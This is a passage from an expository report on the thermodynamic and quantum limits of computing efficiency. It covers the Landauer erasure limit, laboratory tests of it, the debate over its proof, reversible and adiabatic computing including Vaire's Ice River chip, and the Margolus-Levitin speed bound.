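Sharma lists this figure beside the efficiencies of real chips but warns that erasures and floating-point operations are different units. Converting between them requires knowing how many bits each floating-point operation erases.

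Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. The operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it loses 8 bits if the machine keeps neither input, and intermediate steps lose a few more. Dividing 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule by ten gives a ceiling of 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, about 3.6 million times the 8-bit efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin.

The figure of ten is a guess about an ideal circuit. In ordinary circuits every gate overwrites its previous output, so one operation can erase far more bits than it takes as input. Epoch AI estimates that a 4-bit operation uses 30 to 3,000 switches. If each switch erases one bit, and the number of switches grows with the square of the precision, an 8-bit operation erases 120 to 12,000 bits. The table shows how much these assumptions change the ceiling. Its last column covers switches that use 100 times the minimum energy to be reliable.

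| Bits erased per 8-bit operation | Ceiling at kT ln 2 per bit | Ceiling at 100 times that energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J |
| 120 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J |
| 12,000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J |

Efficiency could therefore improve on Rubin's by a factor of between 30 and 4.5 million. Physics fixes the energy per erasure, but a better circuit design can reduce the number of erasures.

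The newest AI chips use less than a billion times the minimum energy, the figure Chattopadhyay and colleagues give for modern computers. Rubin, for example, uses about 10⁻¹³ joules for an 8-bit operation, which is 36 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit and 3.6 million times the minimum for erasing ten.

### Why a colder chip does not help

The limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling the chip lowers it, but refrigeration also takes energy. Liquid helium boils at 4.2 K, and many superconducting circuits work at that temperature. Erasing a bit there releases at least 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules, 71 times less than at 300 K. Heat does not flow by itself from a chip at 4.2 K into a room at 300 K, so a refrigerator has to pump it out.

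The second law sets the least energy a refrigerator needs to cool a chip. Taking heat Q from the cold chip removes entropy Q/T_cold, and the refrigerator must deliver at least that much entropy to the room. The heat reaching the room is therefore at least Q × T_room/T_cold. The least Q for one erasure is kT_cold ln 2, so T_cold cancels and the room receives at least kT_room ln 2 of heat.

In the helium example, the erasure takes 0.04 × 10⁻²¹ joules and an ideal refrigerator takes another 2.83 × 10⁻²¹. The total is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, exactly the energy needed to erase the bit at room temperature. Adding more refrigerators at temperatures in between does not reduce the total. In *Shakin' All Over* (2020), the philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold proves a general inequality for systems that exchange heat with several reservoirs. If a system takes in heat Q from each reservoir at temperature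 T, the average values of Q/T cannot add up to more than the change in the system's entropy. When all the heat ends up in the room, the inequality again gives kT_room ln 2 per erased bit.

Real refrigerators use more energy than ideal ones, but cooling can still save energy overall, because superconductors carry current without resistance and cold transistors leak less. Today's chips use millions of times the minimum energy, which leaves a lot of room for such savings. The minimum falls only if the surroundings are colder, as they would be in deep space or in the far future, when the universe has cooled.

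### Why fast and reliable erasure costs more

A device releases only kT ln 2 if it stays in thermal equilibrium throughout the erasure. Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, point out that this is impossible in a finite time. For a particle in a fluid, the extra cost comes from drag. Drag grows in proportion to speed, so moving the particle the same distance in half the time doubles the energy lost. The average heat for a slow erasure of duration τ is then

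heat = kT ln 2 + B/τ

where B depends on the device. It is smaller for small particles that move short distances, so a tiny memory can be both fast and close to the limit. According to Rolandi and colleagues, no schedule of pushes can avoid this kind of loss in systems dominated by drag. The best schedule can only bring B down to a minimum set by how far the system has to move.

A memory also has to hold its bit against thermal noise, which requires an energy barrier between 0 and 1. The chance that noise carries the system over a barrier of energy E in one attempt is roughly e^(−E/kT). An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If noise had one chance per tick to flip each transistor, there would be 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances a second. Keeping errors below one a second would take a barrier of about 46 kT, or 67 times the Landauer limit. This simple estimate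 falls within the 10 to 100 times that Epoch AI allows for reliability.

A machine could in principle recover the barrier energy, so it adds to the cost of today's designs without raising the limit.

The minimum heat is lower if erasure is allowed to fail sometimes. If a reset succeeds with probability p, the minimum average heat is kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. This is 0.19 kT at 80% success, 0.49 kT at 95% and 0.64 kT at 99%, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect reset. Raising the success rate from 95% to 100% accounts for more than a quarter of the minimum heat of a perfect reset. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) describes a test with a micro-mechanical memory, in which heat varied with the error rate as predicted.

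### Measuring a single erasure

For fifty years nobody tested the limit directly, because the heat from one erasure is too small to measure with a thermometer. Physicists then learned to calculate that heat from a particle's movements and the forces acting on it.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first such test in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account. The memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam jumped between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, creating two traps. The bead stood for 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right.

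At full laser power the barrier between the traps was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds on average to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT and moved the water cell so that the flow pushed the bead towards the left trap. They then stopped the flow and raised the barrier again. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times, with pushes lasting 5 to 40 seconds.

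The average heat fell roughly as 1/τ. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT, with errors of about 0.15 kT on each measurement. Individual runs varied widely, and some released less heat than the limit because thermal noise happened to push the bead in the right direction. The second law allows this because it constrains only the average.

This test had two weaknesses. The bead ended up in the correct trap at most about 95% of the time, so the team averaged only over the runs that succeeded. They also did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier. Based on simulations, they put the heat they had left out at 10% of the limit. (The paper also gives it as 0.7 kT, which would be the whole limit, so this is probably a misprint for 0.07.)

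Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the first weakness by using a higher barrier of 13 kT. They tracked a particle 200 nanometres wide with a camera and updated the voltages around it every 10 milliseconds, so that it moved as if in a landscape with two valleys. Every erasure succeeded. The work needed for very slow erasure was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

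They also ran a control experiment in which they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but never tilted the landscape. The particle finished in either valley at random, so there were two possible states before and two after. In the slow limit this took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of energy, which is compatible with zero. The control is the best evidence that erasure takes energy because it reduces the number of states, not because it moves the particle.

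Efficient erasure can also be slow. In the experiment, the particle took about 15 seconds to drift from one valley to the other. Based on the team's fitted formula, getting within 10% of the limit would take about five minutes per bit.

Other researchers have tested memory closer to the kind used in computers. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports erasing tiny magnetic islands with external magnetic fields. The energy lost agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations.

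### The superconducting vortex bit

Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller and faster candidate. A magnetic field can pass through a superconducting film in separate threads, each surrounded by a whirl of current called a vortex. Defects in the film hold a vortex in place, and where two defects lie a few nanometres apart, the vortex's position can represent a bit. The team used an alternating current to push a single vortex back and forth in a niobium film 55 nanometres thick at 4.2 K.

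A magnetic sensor on a fine tip tracked the vortex to within about 0.3 nanometres. Friction-like losses make the vortex lag behind the force, and the team used this lag to calculate the work per cycle without measuring heat. For one pair of sites, the work was as low as four times the Landauer limit at 4.2 K. In some slow or gentle cycles it fell below the limit.

According to Fridman and colleagues, this doesn't break the second law. When the drive is slow, the vortex has time to hop between the sites by itself, several thousand times a second at the pairs with the lowest barriers, so it cannot store a bit for a full cycle. Entropy that leaves the vortex while the current holds it on one side returns when the current stops holding it there.

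They also state that their steady alternating drive is incompatible with Landauer's erasure procedure. An erasure starts from an unknown state and ends in a chosen one, whereas their drive moves the vortex across and back in every cycle, always from a known position. The figure for erasure therefore comes from a computer simulation fitted to the measured behaviour. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the figure is about five times the Landauer limit at 150,000 operations a second.

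Five times the limit at 4.2 K is 2.0 × 10⁻²² joules. Adding the energy an ideal refrigerator would use brings the total to 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, also five times the limit at room temperature. The team estimates that a vortex memory could reach 250 million operations a second at about ten times the limit, but their equipment could not test this.

### Norton's objections and the replies

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, but philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone has proved it. In *Eaters of the lotus*, Norton (2005) objected that the precise result covers only erasures that include an irreversible expansion, such as removing the wall from the box, and that nobody had shown that every erasure needs this step.

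Norton (2011), in *Waiting for Landauer*, added that many proofs treat uncertainty about the data as if it were thermodynamic entropy. A molecule trapped on the right side of the wall stays there whether or not anyone knows it, so it is not obvious why an observer's ignorance should add k ln 2 to the box's entropy.

Ladyman and Robertson (2013) answered in *Landauer Defended* by defending a proof based on a complete cycle. Someone inserts the wall, copies the molecule's position into a memory, lets the gas expand against a piston to gain kT ln 2 of work, and then erases the memory. If erasure took less than kT ln 2 of work on average, the cycle would turn heat from the room into work with no other effect, which would violate the second law.

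The proof derives the principle from the second law. *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* treats this dependence as the basis of the best objection, which Norton raised with John Earman, and concedes that a principle derived from the second law adds little to the defence of that law against Maxwell's demon. For a limit on computing, though, it doesn't matter whether the principle is a separate law or follows from the second law.

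Norton's later objection is based on thermal noise, which can always reverse a molecular-scale process by chance. In Norton's analysis, the odds that the process has finished rather than reverted are e^(ΔS/k) to 1, where ΔS is the entropy it creates. Creating k ln 2 of entropy gives odds of only 2 to 1, and odds of 20 to 1 require 3k. By the same formula, odds of 10²⁰ to 1 would require 46k, so a reliable erasure would always take far more energy than Landauer's minimum.

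Myrvold replies with a proof that allows for noise. Suppose one procedure takes n distinguishable states to the same final state, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the average amounts of entropy it creates from each. Then

e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) + … + e^(−δₙ/k) ≤ 1

For two states, a procedure could erase a 0 while creating only 0.1k of entropy, but erasing a 1 would then create at least 2.35k. The average of the two is never below k ln 2. Myrvold also argues that noise makes the heat unpredictable in any single run, but that the average over many runs can come arbitrarily close to the limit if the process is slow enough.

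The disagreement depends largely on what counts as part of the machine. Myrvold treats the forces that push the particle as external and leaves out whatever produces them. Jun and colleagues likewise exclude the energy used by their camera and computer. Norton's analysis covers the memory and everything around it, all governed by a single fixed law of motion, so it includes the energy that the apparatus guiding the erasure needs to work reliably.

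The experiments therefore refute the idea that moving a particle must itself create several k of entropy, but they do not show how much entropy a self-contained computer would have to create. One controller could serve many bits at once, as a clock does in today's chips, so the entropy it creates would be divided among them. If every erasure had to create 46k of entropy, the ceiling would drop from 3.5 × 10¹⁹ to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J.

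Norton no longer disputes that there is a minimum. The 2025 paper derives k ln 2 for any erasure that meets both of its conditions, but Norton still maintains that noise keeps real processes well above it. If Norton is right, efficiency still has a ceiling, and it is lower than k ln 2 alone would imply.

### The limit covers erasure only

An operation that loses no information has no Landauer minimum. Flipping a bit loses none, because flipping it again restores the original. Adding two whole numbers also loses none if the machine keeps one of them along with the sum, because subtraction then recovers the other. The 8 lost bits in Forethought's conversion come from discarding both inputs, which addition does not require.

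*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that supports this distinction. Researchers slowly moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing known information, and the energy lost was much less than kT ln 2. Reversible computing avoids erasure, so it could exceed Forethought's efficiency ceiling, as Forethought notes. Such a computer would still have to dissipate kT ln 2 for each bit it eventually had to clear from its memory.

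## Reversible computing and the price of going slowly

### Gates that keep their inputs

An ordinary AND gate discards about 1.19 of the 2 bits of information it receives if all four pairs of input bits are equally likely. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if each output could have come from only one input, so that every step can run backwards.

The Toffoli gate, which the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli described in 1980, computes AND without losing any information. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two.

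| Inputs | AND gate | Toffoli gate, third bit starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The four outputs on the right all differ, so each one corresponds to only one input, and applying the gate a second time restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 1 instead, it ends up holding the NAND of the first two bits, which is the opposite of AND. Engineers can make any logic circuit out of NAND gates, so reversible gates can run any program that ordinary ones can. The difficulty is handling the extra bits they keep.

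### Compute, copy, run backwards

Landauer considered a computer that never deletes anything, but decided that its memory would fill up too quickly for the computer to be useful, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). A chip as fast as NVIDIA's Rubin would fill 17.5 million gigabytes of memory a second if it saved 8 bits for every 8-bit operation.

In 1973 Charles Bennett, Landauer's younger colleague at IBM, found a way to clear the leftover bits without erasing them:

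1. Run the program forwards on reversible gates and save the leftover bits.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. This step is reversible too, because the machine only has to flip a blank bit wherever the answer has a 1.
3. Run the first stage backwards, which turns every leftover bit back into a 0.

The machine ends with the input, the answer and a clean memory, after about twice as many steps as an ordinary computer. If it later deletes the answer, the Landauer limit applies to the deleted bits but not to the steps that produced them.

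That can be a very large saving. AI programs spend most of their operations multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations but produces only a million numbers. If each number is 32 bits long, erasing them all afterwards means erasing 0.016 bits per operation, whereas Forethought assumed ten. The Landauer limit would then allow about 2 × 10²² operations per joule, some 600 times Forethought's ceiling.

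Bennett's first method keeps all the leftovers in memory until the backward run begins. In 1989 Bennett published a second method, which clears them along the way. The machine runs one segment of the program, saves a snapshot of its state, runs the next segment from there and saves another. It then runs the first segment backwards to clear the first snapshot. Two segments therefore take three runs, and the memory never holds more than two snapshots.

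The machine can treat those two segments as one long segment and repeat the procedure. Each doubling of the program's length then triples the number of runs and adds one snapshot. Grouping more segments at each level saves time but takes more memory. The table shows the trade-off for a program of 1,048,576 segments.

| Segments grouped at each level | Runs per segment, on average | Most snapshots held at once |
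|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,325 | 21 |
| 32 | 15 | 125 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 2,047 |
| 1,048,576 | 2 | 1,048,576 |

If an ordinary program takes time T and memory S, Bennett's second method takes time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to S × log T. ε can be any number above zero, but the memory needed grows steeply as ε shrinks. Lange, McKenzie and Tapp proved in 2000 that a reversible machine can do the same computation with hardly any extra memory, though their method can take exponentially longer.

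It is unclear whether every general method must use extra time or memory like this. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) proves that reversible machines need extra time or memory when a program depends on an "oracle", a black box that returns answers in one step. Bennett's method achieves the lower bounds in that proof. For programs without an oracle, the paper only conjectures the same.

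Many programs also have their own shortcuts. Adding a × b to a running total is reversible if the machine keeps a and b, because it can recompute the product and subtract it. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of such steps. Rounding isn't reversible, because it discards digits.

### Charging a wire gradually

Reversible logic alone saves very little energy. An ordinary transistor circuit uses thousands of times more energy than the Landauer limit each time it switches, whether or not it erases anything, because of how it charges its wires.

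In a conventional chip, charging a wire of capacitance C from a fixed supply voltage V and then discharging it turns about CV² of energy into heat. Half is lost in the transistor while the wire charges, whatever the transistor's resistance, and the other half is lost when the wire discharges.

Raising the supply voltage gradually avoids most of this loss. If the voltage rises steadily over a time τ, the current is CV/τ. A current I flowing through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so over the whole ramp

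heat = (CV/τ)² × R × τ = CV² × (RC/τ)

In this method, called adiabatic charging, doubling the ramp time halves the heat. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (Frank, Brocato and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula with an added factor for ramps that are not perfectly straight. A transistor with a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), for example, give an RC of 10 picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. With a ramp of 1,000 picoseconds, charging the wire wastes 1% of CV² instead of 50%.

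The charge must also be brought back down gradually, which requires reversible logic. If a transistor connects a wire to a supply at a different voltage, current rushes through and wastes energy in proportion to the square of the difference. Frank and colleagues call this a "spark". To avoid sparks, the circuit must match the supply to the voltage already on the wire, which it can do reliably only if other wires still carry the information that determined that voltage. Designers must also avoid turning a transistor off while current is flowing through it, and avoid diodes, which always waste some voltage.

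Most adiabatic circuits break at least one of these rules. *RENESIS* (2026) describes the practical designs as "quasi-adiabatic", with leftover losses from leakage, imperfect clocks and the minimum voltage at which transistors turn on. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) points out that breaking the rules causes a loss proportional to CV², which slowing the ramp does not reduce.

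Frank and colleagues designed a circuit family, S2LAL, that follows every rule. It needs four wires for each logical bit and eight power supplies whose voltages rise and fall in turn. A clock cycle takes eight ramps, so with the 1,000-picosecond ramp above, the clock would run at 125 megahertz, about a fifteenth of an H100's clock speed.

Adiabatic gates also switch more often than ordinary ones. In the usual adiabatic design, each bit has a pair of wires, and one of the two charges and discharges in every cycle even if the bit stays the same. If only a tenth of an ordinary chip's transistors switch in a given cycle, adiabatic gates switch about ten times as often, so losing a tenth as much energy per switch would save no energy overall.

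### The same work on ten slow chips

If an adiabatic chip runs at a tenth of its full speed, it uses a tenth of the energy per operation and does a tenth as many operations per second, so its power falls to a hundredth. Ten of these slowed chips do as much work per second as one chip at full speed, using a tenth of the power.

| | Operations per second | Energy per operation | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
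| One chip at full speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One chip at half speed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two chips at half speed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ten chips at a tenth of full speed | 1 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Halving the clock speed of a reversible chip halves the energy per operation and cuts power, the energy used per second, by a factor of four. Descriptions of reversible computing often confuse the two. In an interview with FirstPrinciples, Hannah Earley, a founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire, said that slowing the clock by a factor of two cuts energy by a factor of four, which is true of power but not of energy per operation. She correctly concluded that twice as many chips could do the same work for half the power bill.

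RENESIS warns that slowing an adiabatic circuit down can make it look better, so an energy figure means little without the speed at which it was measured.

Whether running more chips at lower speed saves money depends on the price of the chips. Suppose an adiabatic chip matched an H100 in speed, price (about $30,000) and full-speed electricity cost (about $3,000 over five years). Two of them at half speed would cost $60,000 plus $1,500 for electricity, nearly twice the $33,000 for one at full speed. Using two at half speed would save money only if each chip cost less than $1,500, and using ten at a tenth of full speed only if each cost less than $300.

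### Leakage sets a best speed

A slower operation gives transistors more time to leak. The total loss per operation is then

loss = a/τ + bτ

where a depends on the resistance, capacitance and voltage, and b is the leakage power. The first term shrinks as τ grows and the second increases. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, at τ = √(a/b), where it comes to 2√(ab). Running the chip any slower wastes energy.

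For the wire in the earlier example, at 0.7 volts and with an assumed leakage of 50 picowatts, the best ramp takes about 10 nanoseconds and loses about 10⁻¹⁸ joules. That is roughly 250 times less than conventional charging loses and 340 times the Landauer limit. The minimum loss scales with the square root of the leakage, so cutting leakage 100-fold would lower the loss only tenfold, and the best ramp would take ten times as long.

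Simulations in *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics* (2019) show that an adiabatic circuit's energy per operation falls in proportion to the clock speed. A conventional circuit's energy per operation stays flat over a wide range of speeds, then rises because of leakage as the clock slows further.

Michael Frank has worked on reversible chips since joining a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1995, and later led research on them at Sandia National Laboratories. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) modelled how much adiabatic switching could improve the transistors in industry plans up to 2037. They let leakage reach half of the total power, the share that minimises the loss. With both kinds of circuit at about 0.25 volts, adiabatic circuits in the model switched up to 405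 times as often per joule as conventional ones. Their slides also give a lower maximum of 104, apparently with each kind of circuit at its own best voltage.

These preliminary results count individual switching events and leave out the extra gates and steps that reversible logic needs to do the same calculation. The largest gains also come at very low power, around 10 milliwatts per chip, so a machine drawing one kilowatt would need 100,000 chips.

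Frank's group at Sandia also simulated shift registers, simple circuits that pass bits along a line, in two older manufacturing processes. The best designs lost only a few attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules) per transistor, even though the simulated wires were large and ran at 1.8 or 3.3 volts. Charging the same wires conventionally would waste at least 16,000 attojoules each time.

### The power supply, errors and the search for a minimum

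Adiabatic chips need a resonator to hold recovered energy until the next cycle. In this circuit, energy swings back and forth between the chip's wires and a store such as a magnetic coil. The resonator's quality factor, Q, measures how slowly the swing dies away. A resonator loses about 2π/Q of its energy in each cycle, so with a Q of 3,000 it loses 0.2%. Even logic that wasted no energy could then cut energy use by a factor of at most about 480.

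Frank and Edwards report a Q of about 3,000 for a resonator designed at Sandia, but only in a simulation with a simple load. To produce the required ramp with flat tops and bottoms, the design combines a basic wave with others at 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 times the frequency, each from its own small circuit. RENESIS leaves the power supply out of its energy figures, so savings calculated from them are larger than a complete chip would achieve.

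In the 1980s Toffoli and Edward Fredkin described an idealised computer with no friction or leakage, made of perfectly hard billiard balls that calculate by colliding. It would need no energy after the first push. However, *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) recounts Bennett's calculation that turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would pull on the balls enough to randomise their paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting such errors means erasing information about them, and the Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for that erasure.

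Earley concludes that computing with no loss is practically impossible, but that a machine can bring the loss per step as close to zero as desired by running slowly enough. The oracle paper likewise reports no known fundamental limit on how far better engineering could reduce the loss. Nobody has found a minimum energy for reversible operations comparable to Landauer's minimum for erasure.

The formula for leakage helps explain why. Current that leaks over an energy barrier falls exponentially as the barrier rises, and so do errors from thermal noise, while the energy lost in switching grows only as the square of the voltage. A designer can therefore raise the barrier, slow the clock and reach a lower minimum energy loss each time. Real transistors would stop following this pattern at some point because electrons also tunnel through the gate insulation, which a higher voltage does not prevent.

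In some quantum systems, the energy loss falls faster than 1/τ as switching slows. Earley cites work by Pidaparthi and Lent showing that it falls exponentially in a system completely isolated from its surroundings. The 1/τ behaviour returns once heat can flow in from outside.

### How reversible machines grow

Earley's main result concerns how fast a computer can run when its heat has to leave through its surface. A conventional computer produces at least a fixed amount of heat per operation, so its total speed can grow only with its surface area, however much hardware it has inside. A reversible computer can use its interior too, but each part has to run more slowly as the machine gets bigger.

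The rule follows from adiabatic loss. In a machine of volume V filled with devices that each run at rate f, the heat per operation is proportional to f, and the total heat per second is proportional to V × f². The machine can shed heat only in proportion to its surface area A, so the maximum f is proportional to √(A/V). Multiplying by the number of devices, which is proportional to V, gives a total speed proportional to √(AV). Frank had found this rule earlier for adiabatic machines, and Earley showed that no design, quantum or classical, can do better at a temperature above absolute zero.

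Increasing a spherical computer's radius tenfold makes it 100 times faster if it is conventional and 316 times faster if it is reversible. The reversible computer's energy per operation falls more slowly than its speed rises. A reversible machine a kilometre across would use about 32 times less energy per operation than one a metre across, but would have a billion times the volume. Even larger machines face stricter limits as gravity becomes important.

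The second part of *Engines of Parsimony* expresses the rule in terms of power P and mass M. A reversible machine's speed grows as √(PM), and a conventional one's only as P. The reversible machine's operations per joule therefore grow as √(M/P). In the strict mathematical sense, energy efficiency has no known ceiling if the machine avoids erasure, but the hardware has to grow with it. Ten times the efficiency takes ten times the mass at constant total speed, or a hundred times the mass at constant power.

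### Ice River

After some prototypes at MIT in the 1990s, practical work on reversible chips slowed because conventional chips were still improving quickly. Earley and Rodolfo Rosini founded Vaire in London in 2021, and Frank joined later. Their first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic and a resonator on one piece of silicon. Frank says in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that no physical chip had done this before.

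Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip uses a 22-nanometre process and runs at 500 megahertz. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor as the energy used by the logic in a cycle divided by the energy lost as heat, which is 1 for an ordinary chip. Vaire measured a factor of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. The share of energy saved is 1 − 1/factor, or 43% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder. Science News similarly reports that the chip uses about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

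The adder is the more informative of the two tests because it computes, while the capacitors only store charge. It shows that a resonator on the chip can return more energy than the resonator and the extra circuitry lose. The saving is still small, since a factor of 1.41 is roughly one year of ordinary progress for AI chips, whose efficiency at the same precision has grown by about 40% a year.

The comparison was also with a similar circuit on a conventional power supply, not with the most efficient chips on the market, which use much newer processes. The reported tests did not cover multiplication, memory or a complete processor. The results are for only one speed, so they do not show whether energy per operation falls as the clock slows, which is the main promise of the technology.

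Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that simulations had suggested a saving of 50% before the chip arrived. Kahn (2025) reported a similar claim from Vaire's early tests of components and noted that nobody had independently verified it. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the resonator. If all its energy passes through the logic, a recovery factor of 1.77 corresponds to a Q of about 11, far below the 3,000 in Sandia's simulation. Vaire wants to raise the clock to 1 gigahertz. This would increase losses in the logic, but small coils tend to lose a smaller share of their energy at higher frequencies.

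Earley told Clarke that the team had focused mostly on the resonator and kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would focus on logic. Vaire's website has news up to September 2026 but none about a second chip. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. FirstPrinciples gives 2027 or 2028 as the target for a product.

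### Superconducting gates and momentum

Superconducting circuits avoid electrical resistance, the main source of adiabatic loss in silicon. One such circuit, the quantum flux parametron, is an ordinary digital device despite its name. It stores a bit in the direction of a current around a small loop. Its energy landscape has two valleys, one for 0 and one for 1, and magnetic fields reshape the landscape during each operation. In the adiabatic version, the fields change slowly enough for the circuit to stay settled in a valley.

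*Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) proposes a faster way to use two linked loops as a NAND gate. The paper describes the circuit's state as a particle rolling in a landscape with four valleys, one for each pair of bits. An earlier method merges two of the valleys and uses high barriers to hold the particle in place if it starts in either of the other two. If the landscape changes too quickly, the particle can jump a barrier and cause an error.

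The new method removes the barrier and lets the particle roll into the opposite valley. A particle starting on the left passes through the middle point in the opposite direction from one starting on the right, so its momentum preserves the bit until the barrier rises again. The gate still merges one pair of states, so its Landauer minimum is 0.35 kT, half that of a full erasure.

In simulations, a slow version of the new gate used about 16 kT per operation and a fast version about 30 kT. Each was six or seven times faster than the earlier method at a similar energy. When the team sped up the earlier method to match the fast version, the earlier method used 108 kT and gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. The fast version failed twice in 10 million runs. That rate is still far too high for a computer, because 10¹⁵ gate operations a second would produce 200 million errors a second.

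Nobody has reported building the gate, and the energy figures exclude the equipment that shapes the magnetic fields. Including the energy for ideal refrigeration raises the total from 16 kT at the circuit's temperature to 16 kT at room temperature, or 6.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. That is within the range Ho and colleagues give for a single silicon switch at its limit, though today's silicon uses far more.

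### The case against, and the replies

Engineers outside Vaire mostly doubt the economics. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University found Ice River exciting but told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow, that adding chips to compensate raises costs, and that the technology will take a long time to spread. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* questions whether a 30% saving will persuade the largest data-centre companies to invest.

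Supporters reply that power and cooling already limit what a chip can do more than the number of transistors does. Frank and Edwards calculate that a chip of fixed size would need eight times as much power to deliver the 14.6-fold increase in performance that industry plans allow by 2037. For a chip like the H100, power would rise from 700 watts to 5,600. Holding power constant would mean slowing the clock by a factor of about seven. If conventional chips have to slow down or leave transistors idle anyway, the speed penalty of adiabatic logic matters less. Cooler chips can also be stacked or placed closer together, which shortens the wires between them.

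This argument is strongest for a company with a fixed supply of electricity and cheap chips. At current prices, the earlier calculation favours fast chips by a wide margin.

Using more chips can make up for slower ones only when a task divides into parts. AI suits this approach well because the thousands of multiplications in a matrix operation do not depend on one another. But a language model must finish each word before starting the next, and its layers run in order. If every chip ran ten times slower, a system with ten times the chips could serve as many users, but each user could wait up to ten times as long for an answer.

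Another objection is that programmers would have to learn to write reversible code. Vaire plans to avoid this by handling the conversion inside the chip, so existing software runs unchanged. The extra gates would still take up space and the backward runs would still take time. Vaire acknowledges in its paper that its chips will need somewhat more silicon and run at lower top speeds.

Past predictions of when the industry would need reversible logic have been too early. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation*, from the 1990s, and *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, a 2005 survey, both extrapolated that the energy per logic operation would have to fall below kT within 20 years. Frank and Edwards put the smallest gate energy in 2022 at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 1,200 kT.

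They expect conventional chips to stop improving at energies well above kT, because thermal noise would make them unreliable, and see only about an eightfold improvement left in the gates themselves. Ho and colleagues also count savings from simpler circuits and shorter wires, and estimate that a 50 to 1,000-fold improvement is possible. If Ho and colleagues are right, chipmakers could keep improving conventional designs into the 2030s or 2040s before having to accept slower clocks and several times as many chips.

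## Limits set by quantum mechanics and cosmology

A reversible computer saves energy by running slowly. Quantum mechanics limits how fast any computer can run, and the future of the universe determines how long a slow one can keep going.

### Energy sets a maximum speed

A computer performs an operation by passing from one physical state to another that is distinguishable from it. In quantum mechanics this takes time, and a system with less energy needs more of it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, considered a system with average energy E, measured from the lowest energy the system can have. They proved that it needs at least a time of

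t = πħ/2E

to reach a state fully distinguishable from its present one. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, about 6 × 10³³ for each joule.

The proof starts with a quantum state as a combination of components with different energies. Each component behaves like a clock hand, turning through an angle x = Eₙt/ħ in time t, where Eₙ is its energy. All the hands start pointing the same way. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one when the hands, weighted by their shares of the combination, cancel, so that the averages of cos x and sin x are both zero. For any x from zero upwards, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaging both sides, with E as the average energy, gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t must be at least πħ/2E.

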